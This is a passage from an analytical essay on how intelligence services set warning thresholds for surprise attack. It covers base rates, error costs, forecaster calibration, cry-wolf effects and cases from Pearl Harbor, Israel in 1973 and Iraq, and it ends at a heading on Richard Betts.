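With a base rate of 1% a month, the first part of the formula is 99, so the required ratio is 11 if B is nine times C and 1 if B is 99 times C. In the second case, no evidence is needed because the base rate alone reaches the threshold. This is the usual justification for precautions that governments keep running permanently, such as radar watches and guards on ammunition stores.

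The base rate matters as much as the costs do. If B is still nine times C, the required ratio is only 1 on a border where attacks come in one month in ten, but 111 where they come in one month in a thousand. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) points out that philosophers who write about the cost of error have mostly left out base rates. Officials may also leave them out when they call for "lower thresholds" everywhere after a disaster on one border.

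An example shows the benefit of a lower threshold. Kaivanto and Steel describe a medical test on which healthy patients score 0 on average and sick patients score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so many healthy people score higher than some sick ones. Suppose analysts could add up each month's indications into a score that was distributed in the same way. With a base rate of 1%, 10,000 months would include 100 attacks and 9,900 quiet months.

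| How B compares with C | Likelihood ratio needed | Attacks that get a warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 9C | 11 | 42 of 100 | about 140 |
| B = 99C | 1 | 84 of 100 | about 1,570 |
| B = 2,000C | 0.05 | 99 of 100 | about 6,900 |

When analysts lower the cut-off, every month that already triggered a warning still does, and some additional months do too. Misses fall because a few of the added months contain an attack, and false alarms rise because the rest do not. Lowering the cut-off can never increase misses or reduce false alarms, regardless of the subject or the analysts' skill.

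With better evidence, analysts can warn of more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. If the average score before an attack were 3 instead of 2, and B were nine times C, they would warn of 76 attacks instead of 42 and raise about 106 false alarms instead of 140. Better collection or better analysis of the reports already on file can achieve this.

In the first row, 42 of about 180 warnings (23%) are correct, although the threshold is 10%, because many of the months that pass the threshold have probabilities well above it. A warning service can therefore be right more often than its threshold suggests. Even if most of its warnings were false, that alone does not show that the threshold was too low.

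Doctors can learn how the scores of sick and healthy people differ by following up a large sample, if necessary with autopsies. No intelligence agency has a comparable sample of attacks. Attackers, unlike diseases, may also try to lower their scores, as Egypt did in 1973 when it announced that it was sending reservists home. The table shows how the trade-off works, but an agency couldn't use it to find its own threshold.

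### Warning now or waiting

The simple rule describes a single choice, but an analyst can also wait twelve hours and look again. Blum and Paté-Cornell modeled that choice and applied the model to the ten days before Pearl Harbor, with an analyst who works for the US Navy's war planners. Naval intelligence believed that all of Japan's aircraft carriers belonged to one strike force and were near Sasebo, Japan, on 26 November 1941. After that, American listening stations picked up nothing from them.

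The analyst starts with beliefs about where the carriers are going. Blum and Paté-Cornell used the planners' own papers to derive a chance of 85.5% for Manila Bay in the Philippines and 9.5% for Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is. Four other targets shared the rest. They divided the Pacific into large triangles and set a probability that the carriers would move from one triangle to the next in each half-day, usually towards their target.

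Every half-day of radio silence then changes the estimates. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of silence at 80% if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean, 50% if they were near a target, and 20% if they were near the Chinese coast or Japan's island bases in the Pacific. Naval intelligence had taken the silence to mean the carriers were still at home. In the model, continued silence also makes a long voyage to Hawaii gradually more likely, because a force heading for Manila Bay should have arrived or revealed itself sooner.

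The last inputs are the costs. The loss from a surprise attack on Oahu counts as 1, and an alert there costs 0.00001. An alert prevents the whole loss if it comes at least two days before the attack, and none of it if it comes later. Costs shrink by 1.5% for each day they are put off, because American commanders wanted to delay war until reinforcements had reached the Philippines.

Every half-day, the analyst compares the expected cost of issuing an alert now with that of issuing it at each later time. Waiting postpones the cost of the alert and may bring new information, but the attack may come with less than two days' notice. The analyst should warn as soon as no later time has a lower expected cost. On 27 November, waiting still had a lower expected cost. By 2 December it no longer did, so the model produced an alert for Oahu five days before the attack.

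On 2 December the chance of an attack on Oahu was too small to show up on the graph. On 5 December the chance of an attack within the next four days was only about half of 1%. The case for an alert came from its low cost relative to the loss it could prevent. If a timely alert prevents the whole loss, the simple threshold A/(eL) is one in 100,000, and half of 1% is 500 times that. An alert on 5 December would therefore have passed the simple test even at several hundred times the cost used in the model.

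Blum and Paté-Cornell say they based their costs only on their own sense of history. Their figures make the loss on Oahu 100,000 times as large as the cost of an alert, while a loss only ten times as large would justify acting on Grabo's 10% chance, if dispersal would have prevented all of it. Her remark doesn't set 10% as the lowest chance worth acting on, so it doesn't contradict their figures. But this leaves a very wide range for the real threshold, and nothing written in 1941 narrows it.

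They also conclude that an attack on Oahu was a much greater concern than one on Manila Bay, which is hard to reconcile with their inputs. They set the loss at Manila Bay at a tenth of the loss on Oahu, but as of 27 November they put the chance of an attack by 11 December at 71% for Manila Bay, while their figures imply about 3% for Oahu. Manila Bay therefore had the larger expected loss, and a navy able to carry out both alerts should have ordered both. The model does show that a target can deserve an alert even when another is far more likely to be attacked.

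Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the carriers will attack something sooner or later, so an alert in their model can be premature but never false. That assumption suits December 1941, when American leaders thought war inevitable, but not a crisis like the Soviet dispute with China in 1969, in which the feared war never came. The results also depend heavily on the starting beliefs. The chance of an attack by 11 December was over 57% if the carriers had orders to sail for Oahu at once, but 3% if their orders allowed delays. The calculation can't show that such beliefs are mistaken. It also can't produce alerts for attacks that nobody has thought of, which is why Blum and Paté-Cornell consider it better suited to tactical than to strategic warning.

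### Whether officials can estimate the probability

A threshold of 10% is of little use if events that people give a 10% chance don't happen about 10% of the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) is the largest test of whether officials' estimates are accurate in this sense. It collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were attending four defence colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

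The officials were badly overconfident. Statements that they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements that they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, at 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each official by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so a lower score is better. Anyone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of the officials did worse than 0.250.

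Officials who first spent two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who hadn't (lower is better). That is a large improvement for two minutes of reading, although answering 50% every time would still have scored better.

For warning, overconfidence at the low end of the scale would be more dangerous than at the high end. An official who refuses to act below 20% would have ignored every statement rated at 10%, although nearly a third of them were true. But these figures don't apply directly to attacks. Many of Friedman's questions came in opposite versions, only one of which could be true, so about half of those statements were true, whereas in most months no attack comes. Friedman advises officials to treat an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than to 10%. That is sensible for questions like those in the survey, but a government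 that did this with every 10% chance of invasion would be on alert almost all the time. Correcting an overconfident estimate of a rare event means moving it towards the base rate rather than towards 50%.

The mirror-image questions also showed that officials tend to believe whatever statement is in front of them. Half were asked whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and half whether Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but over 280 questions they added up to 110%. In 1990 the White House was in effect asking "Is Saddam bluffing?" Subtracting the answer to that question from 100% may therefore give a lower estimate of the chance of invasion than asking "Will Iraq invade?"

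Intelligence analysts did far better in their written work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made between 2005 and 2011, each with a numerical probability. Of these forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. They scored 0.94 on a measure from signal detection theory of how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, where a coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. That is slightly better than the medical test in the example above, which scores 0.92.

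These analysts were underconfident, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. The best correction was to read their 75% as 90%. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) scored another 2,013 forecasts, expressed in words such as "likely", and again found good accuracy but underconfidence.

The two sets of results probably differ because the tasks were different. Friedman's officials gave quick answers on many subjects, while the Canadian analysts wrote considered reports on their own region. A president reacting to a briefing at midnight may be more like the surveyed officials than the Canadian analysts. Not all analysts perform as well as the Canadians. Friedman cites a study of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation, which were very overconfident at first and improved over time.

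The Canadian results don't settle whether analysts can estimate the small probabilities that matter most in warning. The variance that Mandel and Barnes report implies that the forecast events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time, so few of them can have been as rare as a surprise attack. The lowest probability above zero that the unit's analysts could give was 10%, so they couldn't write 2%. The correction that improved the forecasts overall also turned every 10% into zero, so it would have removed a warning that gave a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor.

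An official can work around some of this by calculating the threshold before arguing about the probability. If the threshold is 1% and the advisers' estimates run from 5% to 30%, they don't need to agree on a figure. If the threshold is 15%, their disagreement matters, and collecting more intelligence may be worth the delay.

### How people weigh the two errors by feel

Most people who choose a warning system never write down A, L and e. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) tested how well people choose without them in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In the experiment, 207 people at the University of Arkansas each received $25 and would lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection. The rule puts the threshold for buying protection at 5/20, or 25%.

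When they knew only the odds, the participants as a group came fairly close to the rule. 13% bought protection when the chance of a black ball was 10%, and 70% did when it was 30%. They did worse with warnings. In some rounds a cartoon gremlin, picked at random from a group, told them whether the ball was black or white. Some gremlins were honest, some always said "black" and some always said "white", and the participants knew how many of each there were. If a group contained only honest gremlins and ones that always said "black", a gremlin that said "white" had to be telling the truth. But knowing that the group could raise false alarms made participants distrust its all-clear too, and 28% bought protection after hearing "white", compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest.

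The participants also bid for the right to hear a gremlin. They bid less for less reliable groups, but not by enough. They gave too little weight to the cost of false alarms when black balls were rare, and to the cost of misses when black balls were common. Ugarov and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people treat both kinds of error alike, without working out which will cost them more.

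If officials do the same, they will buy the wrong warning systems. With a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate applies to 99 months in 100, so a small improvement in it can save more than a large improvement in the rate of misses. The participants were playing for small sums with known odds, and their careers weren't at stake, so the experiment can't show how large this mistake is in government. But it suggests that officials should do the calculation on paper.

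### Who should set the threshold

Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1950s about whether researchers can accept a claim without judging how bad an error would be. This is called the problem of inductive risk, and Kaivanto and Steel review the main positions. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that researchers can't avoid the judgment, because evidence always leaves some doubt and anyone who accepts a claim has decided that the remaining doubt is tolerable. They should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An analyst who tells the president "Iraq will invade" has also decided that the remaining doubt is tolerable.

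Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report how probable claims are, not accept or reject them. In warning, the analyst would report a probability, such as 20%, and the policymaker, who knows the downsides of an alert and answers to the public for it, would decide what to do. This division keeps analysts out of policy and rightly leaves the response threshold to the policymaker.

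Reporting probabilities doesn't remove the warning threshold, because national leaders can't read every estimate that analysts produce. Blum and Paté-Cornell note that reports must pass through several layers of review before they reach the top. A reviewer who holds back an estimate of a 2% chance of attack has decided that it isn't worth the president's time, and that judgment depends on what would happen if the attack came.

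Judgments about the costs of error can also affect the evidence before anybody estimates a probability from it. The philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to how researchers record individual observations, such as whether a tissue sample shows a malignant tumour. The order-of-battle analysts of 1950 made a choice of this kind when they refused to count Chinese units they couldn't identify. Anyone who used their record to estimate the chance of Chinese intervention was relying on that choice without knowing it.

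Gregor Betz has argued that researchers can avoid such judgments by hedging their claims thoroughly enough. Mandel and Barnes found that about 16% of the intelligence forecasts they examined used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into a number. Such hedging means that nobody can say the forecasts were wrong, but it also prevents policymakers from comparing them with a threshold.

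It is probably best for policymakers to state the costs of the two errors before a crisis and for analysts to apply them when deciding what to report to them. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst uses only the policymaker's costs. The warning threshold should then be no higher than the lowest probability at which the policymaker would take any action. In 1941 nobody had written such costs down, so a real analyst would have had to guess them. Officials have reasons not to write them down, since a figure for acceptable losses would look terrible if a newspaper published it, and an enemy who learned the threshold could try to stay below it.

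If officials won't say how bad they consider each error, others can work backwards from the thresholds they use, which Kaivanto and Steel call reverse engineering. A general who won't move until an attack is 50% likely treats a needless alert as just as bad as a missed attack. A minister who insists on 95% treats the needless alert as 19 times as bad. These ratios may not reflect what either official believes, because people also choose thresholds out of habit or convenience. But a minister who is shocked by the implied ratio has a good reason to lower the threshold.

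### When the loss seems unlimited

Grabo thinks that even tenuous evidence that a terrorist group has acquired a nuclear weapon and is preparing to set it off in an American city calls for action. A very large L does make the threshold very low. But treating L as unlimited, because the loss seems too large to put into a formula, makes the threshold A/(eL) zero. Any chance of attack, however small, then justifies any alert the government can pay for. No evidence could justify standing down, because no evidence brings the probability to exactly zero. In the example with 10,000 months, analysts would warn in all of them, and nobody could tell the 100 that mattered from the rest.

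Treating losses as unlimited also makes it impossible to set priorities. If there are rumours of bombs in two cities and only one search team, the team should go where it can expect to prevent more harm. Officials who call both losses unlimited cannot compare the two threats, even if one rumour comes from a trusted source and the other from an unreliable one.

The worst mistake is to treat the loss as unlimited on one side only. Grabo writes that the fear of provoking a nuclear war could outweigh the fear of a surprise attack. Suppose an alert itself adds a probability q of a war as bad as the one the government fears. The cost of the alert is then A + qL, and the threshold becomes

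p > A/(eL) + q/e

As L grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second doesn't change. If the alert adds one percentage point to the chance of war and would prevent half the loss, the threshold can't fall below 2%, even if L is the end of civilisation. A government that counts only the loss from surprise might order the alert at a probability of 0.1% and make the catastrophe more likely.

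A rough range for L is usually enough to avoid these mistakes. If an alert costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a loss between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the threshold is between 0.02% and 0.2%, provided the alert provokes nobody. Officials can debate figures like these, but they shouldn't trust their estimates of the probability of attack to the same precision, since neither Friedman nor Mandel and Barnes tested whether anyone can tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.2% chance. Officials would probably do more good by looking for a cheaper or less provocative alert than by arguing over which of those two probabilities is right.

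## How past errors move the threshold

Few officials calculate a threshold before a crisis, and many base theirs on experience. They want stronger evidence after several needless alerts and settle for weaker evidence after a disaster. Some of this is sensible, since a record of errors can show how far to trust a source. But when attacks are rare, even a good warning system has a poor record, because most of its alerts are false alarms.

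### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose an attack comes on one day in 1,000. A warning system detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of quiet days. Over 100,000 days, the system would detect about 90 of 100 attacks and raise about 4,995 false alarms on the 99,900 quiet days. About 1.8% of its alarms would therefore be correct, or one for about every 55 false alarms.

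Such an alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of an attack that day from 0.1% to 1.8%, while having no alarm lowers it to about one in 9,500. But the officer on duty gets about 18 false alarms in an average year, and in seven years out of ten there is no attack. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, which nobody could expect from reports of ambiguous troop movements.

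Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, applies the same two error rates to an imaginary scanner that looks for explosives in air cargo. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain a bomb. The scanner raises 590 alarms, of which 90 (15%) are real. Its developers are pleased because it catches nine bombs in ten and rarely flags a harmless item. Its operators see it less favorably, but just as accurately, because most of the boxes they open contain no bomb.

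Cazares suggests sending only the flagged items through a second, more expensive scanner. In the example, 88 of the second scanner's 108 alarms (81%) are real, and it misses only two more bombs. The same second test would raise the share of real alarms in the first example from 1.8% to about 31%. A government could similarly answer a first alarm with a reconnaissance flight instead of a mobilisation. But this calculation assumes that whatever caused an error in the first test won't cause one in the second. If an attacker has disguised its preparations as an exercise, the disguise may mislead both the analyst and the pilot.

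### What false alarms do to the people who hear them

Two cases from 1987 illustrate the cry-wolf effect. An Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. According to a press report that Cazares cites, somebody had turned off the ship's audible radar alarm because its beeping was a nuisance. A train collision near Baltimore killed 15 people, and investigators found that someone had muffled the warning whistle in the cab with tape. Newspapers covered these cases because they ended badly. They don't report on crews that put up with the noise, so the cases can't show how common or how strong the effect is.

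Weather forecasts allow a better test because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and keep count. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's 2009 article *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared tornadoes across parts of the United States that had different recent rates of false alarms. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, the expected number of deaths from a tornado was 12% to 29% higher.

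Other studies found that false alarms had much less effect. In 1996 two hurricanes threatened South Carolina within two months, and both came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked coastal residents about their decisions and reported in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. In a laboratory experiment described in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn gave participants advice that was sometimes wrong and had them decide whether to salt a town's roads. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

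The effect therefore seems real but far from automatic. People in South Carolina could see on television that the storm existed and had hit their neighbours, which gave them a reason to excuse the forecasters. Officials usually see no such evidence when an intelligence warning comes to nothing, so they may react more like people in tornado-prone areas. But officials can question the person who warned them. None of these studies tested officials.

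Grabo describes a case in which false alarms changed what analysts were willing to write. In the autumn of 1969, American intelligence saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plain of Jars in Laos, and from the first week of October analysts forecast a major offensive. After eight weeks they dropped the forecast. They still believed it, but readers had begun to question it and it was losing its impact. They renewed the warning in mid-January, and the offensive came a month later. In 1971 the same North Vietnamese division began a similar buildup, with heavy artillery. The analysts again forecast attacks but mostly avoided saying that they were imminent, and there was almost no tactical warning before the assault in mid-December. The 1969 gap did little harm because the renewed warning came early enough, but it shows that the warning threshold can rise along with the response threshold.

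Ignoring a source that is often wrong can also be reasonable. For at least a year before June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that North Korea would attack on a particular date. When another report named a date in June, analysts gave it no more weight than the others. Grabo thinks they had no reason to give it more, because the sources were doubtful and North Korean or Soviet intelligence may have planted most of the reports. But a wrong date is mainly evidence that the source is unreliable, and only very weak evidence that North Korea won't attack at all. An adversary that plants false dates may be doing so because it intends to attack.

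Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who later co-wrote the Pearl Harbor model, included the cry-wolf effect in a general model of warning systems in 1986. Her article *Warning Systems in Risk Management* combines models of the signals, people's responses and the consequences. In the response model, people remember how good earlier alerts were. A lower warning threshold gives more time to act, but it also produces more false alerts, which make people less likely to respond to the next one. The best threshold has to balance the extra time against the weaker response.

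The earlier example, which compared cut-offs over an imaginary 10,000 months with 100 attacks, shows how much this can matter. The shares of warnings that officials act on are invented, but the other figures follow from that example.

| Analysts' cut-off | Attacks that get a warning | Warnings that are right | Warnings officials act on | Attacks that meet a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42 of 100 | 23% | 90% | 38 |
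| Middle | 84 of 100 | 5% | 60% | 50 |
| Low | 99 of 100 | 1.4% | 20% | 20 |

A lower cut-off can increase the number of misses if officials remember false alarms, because they may not act on later warnings, and a warning that nobody acts on still ends in a miss. If officials always responded, a lower cut-off could only reduce misses. The best cut-off in this example is the middle one, but it would be lower if officials were more forgiving. Nobody has measured how forgiving real officials are.

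### Warnings that were correct when issued

Hitler reportedly postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times, often at the last minute. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counter-intelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about the postponements and nearly every date, from 12 November 1939 to 10 May 1940. He gave a week's notice of the final date. According to Grabo, the Dutch ignored this warning and did not even alert their forces. The French, who had also received several false alarms, seem to have ignored their own intelligence service, which told them firmly on 9 May that the attack would come the next day.

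Belgium had received many of the same warnings and put its forces on general alert. This suggests that a run of false alarms doesn't have to make a government ignore the next warning. Belgium still surrendered 18 days later, but that was because Germany was much stronger.

Oster was reporting real decisions, and each postponement left the German army where it was. His reports should have made the Dutch less sure of any particular date but surer that Germany meant to attack. Grabo therefore calls these warnings valid when issued, and thinks that an apparent delay is no reason to relax. A Dutch official who only counted the 29 failed dates would have been misled into putting the chance of the thirtieth at perhaps one in 30. Even at those odds, a one-night alert would have been worth ordering if it could prevent 30 times as much loss as it caused.

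An attack that an alert deters looks like a false alarm too. Suppose an adversary is preparing to attack in four of every ten cases in which analysts warn, and a visible alert deters three of those four attacks. The record will show one attack for every ten warnings. An official with a response threshold of 20% will conclude that the warnings no longer justify an alert, although the chance of attack without one is 40%. If the official stops ordering alerts, the adversary will carry out all four attacks.

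Michael Handel, a scholar of strategic surprise, described the paradox of the self-negating prophecy, in which a warning prompts defensive preparations that lead the enemy to call off its attack, making the warning look mistaken. Any analyst whose warning was wrong can therefore claim that it prevented an attack. The other side's archives may eventually show whether it had planned one, but the official who must decide about the next alert can't wait for them.

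### Israel from May to October 1973

Israel had two war scares in the year before Egypt and Syria attacked it. Late in 1972, reports reached Jerusalem that President Sadat of Egypt had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Prime Minister Golda Meir called in her ministers and service chiefs on 1 December, according to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan expected local shooting along the Suez Canal rather than a full attack, and no war followed.

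The second scare was more serious. In April 1973 Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt and seemed to provide the long-range strike force that Israeli intelligence thought Egypt was waiting for. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* describes the response as "by the book". Israel shared its information with the White House and the CIA and updated its war plans down to divisional level, and the government finally directed the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was less confident and kept the army on a heightened alert, Blue-White, until August. The alert consisted largely of measures such as forming new units early and moving stores closer to the fronts. Published estimates of its cost range from about $10 million to several times that.

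No attack came in May, so Zeira seemed to have been right and Elazar to have spent the money for nothing. There is some direct evidence that this mattered in the autumn. A reader's notes on Hypothesis, a website for annotating documents, quote an account of a meeting shortly before the war. Aerial photographs of the Golan Heights showed 850 Syrian tanks deployed forward, up from 250 in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. A senior intelligence officer named Shalev explained the Egyptian buildup as an exercise, reminded Meir that military intelligence had been right in May, and again rated the risk of war as low. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, an Israeli army investigation after the war found that Egypt and Syria knew how heavily Israel relied on its estimate of how deterred the Arabs were, and supplied plenty of false information about their fear of Israel.

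Shalev's argument was poor even if his memory was accurate. Military intelligence had been right about 250 tanks and two batteries, but that was a weak reason to expect it to be right about 850 tanks and 31 batteries. Egypt had also received large Soviet arms deliveries during 1973, including Scud missiles in late August. An official who asked why the May forecast had been right would have found that some of the reasons no longer held.

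Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, argues instead that most Israeli leaders did come to expect war, and that their main error was to underrate the Egyptian and Syrian armies. Dayan began to worry about a Syrian attack on 24 September, when the general commanding the northern front reported an unprecedented buildup. Two days later Dayan visited the Golan and saw that Syria had placed its missile batteries at the front rather than around Damascus. Israel then increased its tanks on the Golan from 70 to 188 by 5 October. Dayan began to worry about Egypt only on the evening of 4 October, after news that Soviet aircraft had come to evacuate the families of Soviet advisers. By the next morning, in Ben-Zvi's account, Israel's leaders expected war, with Zeira the only notable exception.

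On the morning of 6 October the leaders were virtually certain that an attack would come that day. Elazar asked for a full mobilisation of combat reserves and a pre-emptive air strike on Syria. Dayan opposed both. He thought the regular army and the air force could hold the lines until the reserves arrived, and he feared that the world would blame Israel for the war if it struck first. Meir at first sided with him, but she authorised a large-scale mobilisation less than five hours before the war began.

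The cry-wolf effect can't explain Dayan's choice that morning, because false alarms raise the threshold for acting by making people doubt that an attack is coming, and Dayan no longer doubted it. In terms of the rule for alerts, he thought a full mobilisation and a first strike would prevent too little of the loss to justify the political damage, so even a probability close to 100% was not enough. The May alert could have affected decisions earlier, in the second half of September and the first days of October, when a call-up would have been most useful.

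Several other findings count against giving the May alert too much weight. By 5 October, five of military intelligence's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but the officials who relied on the service didn't know this. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* notes that Elazar put the regular army on high alert that day even though Zeira rated war extremely unlikely. So Elazar was willing to order another alert after the apparently needless one in May. His mistake, and Dayan's, was to think that regular troops could hold out without the reserves. Doran, in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*, traces such confidence to the victory of 1967, which left Israelis feeling safe behind invincible walls. Past success, like past error, can evidently distort a threshold.

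The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal* summarises another explanation, from the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph. Meir and Dayan knew that Israel had secret listening devices on Egyptian telephone and cable lines, and they relied on them to reveal any move towards war. They did not know that the devices were switched off. If Bar-Joseph is right, the silence reassured them more than the memory of May did.

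The quiet end to the spring alert gave Zeira's service an argument that it used in the autumn, and it probably helped keep Zeira's estimate in place longer than it should have been. It doesn't seem to have made Elazar or the analysts unwilling to raise the alarm. Ben-Zvi's account needs some caution because it relies heavily on the report of the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, and witnesses before such an inquiry have an incentive to recall that they saw the war coming.

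### Whether needless alerts are worth their cost

According to Grabo, most professional warning analysts would rather alert officials several times in error than fail once to warn them of a real attack. She thinks it would have been better to predict Chinese intervention in Korea and be wrong than to contribute even indirectly to the disaster that followed. Handel similarly thought that, for a country in Israel's position, several needless alerts do less harm than one missed attack.

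The number of needless alerts a government can afford for each real attack is B/C, where B is the saving from a needed alert and C is the cost of a needless one. If a needless alert cost $40 million and a timely one would have saved $2 billion, a government could afford 50 needless alerts for each attack. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the 1973 war, so the true saving could have been much larger. At almost any plausible figures, one or two more alerts like that of May 1973 would have cost far less than a timely alert would have saved.

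The argument weakens as alerts multiply. Suppose each needless alert makes the next one 2% less effective, because reservists turn up late or commanders take it less seriously. After 50 needless alerts, the fifty-first would prevent only about 36% of what the first could have. The government could then justify about 28 needless alerts before an attack, not 50. An enemy who noticed this could stage repeated exercises to wear down its victim, at little cost to itself. Alerts that might provoke a war would be too dangerous to repeat even 28 times.

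Grabo also acknowledges that an intelligence service that always presented the worst case would lose all credibility. Her preference for several false alerts over one miss is therefore good advice for a service that rarely warns, but it would harm one that already warns every week. She sees the American service as one that rarely warns. In her experience, the typical professional warns too softly, sometimes so softly that readers have to ask whether they have been warned.

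### After a miss

After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the officials who had least expected it became the most worried that Romania would be next. Grabo recalls a senior intelligence official saying they had been wrong not to take the worst-case view of Czechoslovakia and must now take it of Romania. But there was almost no sign of Soviet troops massing on the Romanian border. None had moved into Bulgaria, and no more were moving into Hungary. Warning analysts, who had spent the summer trying to raise the alarm, now sometimes tried to calm people down about Romania, which the Soviets did not invade.

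The officials had some reason to worry more than before, since Moscow had just shown that it would invade an ally, but they gave too little weight to the absence of a buildup. Suppose the invasion tripled the chance of an attack on Romania from 1% to 3%. If American intelligence would have detected nine in ten buildups for such an attack, seeing none should have lowered the estimate to about 0.3%.

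This mood seldom lasts. After a failure, Grabo says, investigators look for overlooked reports, managers revise the lists of indicators, and analysts who had been ignored are suddenly in demand. Reports that would normally stay on an analyst's desk reach senior officials. She thinks analysts with the same attitude before the invasion of Czechoslovakia would have reached much firmer judgments about it. The evidence was much stronger before the invasion, but officials were less willing to believe it.

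*Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) describes such swings as changes in the cut-off rather than in how well a service tells threats from harmless events. McClelland suggests that a well-publicised mistake leads people to move the cut-off away from that mistake, which makes the opposite mistake more likely.

One of McClelland's examples involves two American warships in the Gulf. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the USS Stark off Bahrain. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not consider it hostile. In July 1988, the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The timing is consistent with the first error making crews quicker to fire, but the Vincennes was also exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats that morning, which could have had the same effect on any crew.

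The other example is the false alarm about Iraq that followed the missed attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. McClelland offers the link between the two as reasonable speculation. In experiments, people change their cut-off when the costs of the two errors change. But a disaster often makes the cost of a miss more vivid without making it larger, and the experiments don't show how much difference that makes in an intelligence agency.

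After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further advanced than Western intelligence had believed. Analysts who remembered this error had a reason unrelated to 11 September to distrust reassuring evidence. Iraq had also deceived inspectors before, so its denials were weak evidence.

These past errors changed the burden of proof as well as the standard. The United Nations had required Iraq to account for its weapons since 1991, and in November 2002 the Security Council demanded a full declaration. In effect, Iraq had to prove that it had none. That rule can be defensible for inspections, because the inspected government knows where its weapons are or what became of them, but it is a bad rule for estimating whether the weapons exist. The presidential commission that examined the failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded in 2005 that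 analysts had adopted it anyway and required proof that Iraq did not have active weapons programmes. A country without such programmes has little evidence to offer, and analysts who expect concealment can treat even that as a sign of guilt.

Different parts of the same government can draw opposite lessons from past errors. According to McClelland, analysts of terrorism learned from 11 September, and again from the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, that missing a threat is much worse for them than raising many false alarms. Analysts of weapons programmes learned from Iraq to avoid any accusation of exaggerating. When a president reads "possible" in reports from both groups, the word may therefore reflect very different amounts of evidence.

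Critics blame an agency for failing to warn, the agency becomes readier to warn, and critics then blame it for a false alarm. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers call this pattern "accountability ping-pong" in their 2011 article *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. They want agencies to score the accuracy of their forecasts and to keep judgments about probability separate from judgments about which error is worse. An agency could then show whether its analysts had misread the evidence or had applied a threshold that critics objected to only after the event.

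A single error doesn't show that the threshold was wrong. In the earlier example, analysts who applied the right threshold when a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm still missed 58 of every 100 attacks, and more than three-quarters of their warnings were false. An inquiry into any one of those misses would probably recommend lowering the threshold, and an inquiry into any of the false alarms would probably recommend raising it, but either change would be a mistake.

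To do better, agencies would need a long record of ordinary forecasts, but their wording often prevents them from keeping one. McClelland searched several years of unclassified American intelligence estimates. All of them included a page explaining a standard set of probability words, but they rarely used those words and far more often used vague ones such as "could".

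## Richard Betts on why warned governments fail to respond

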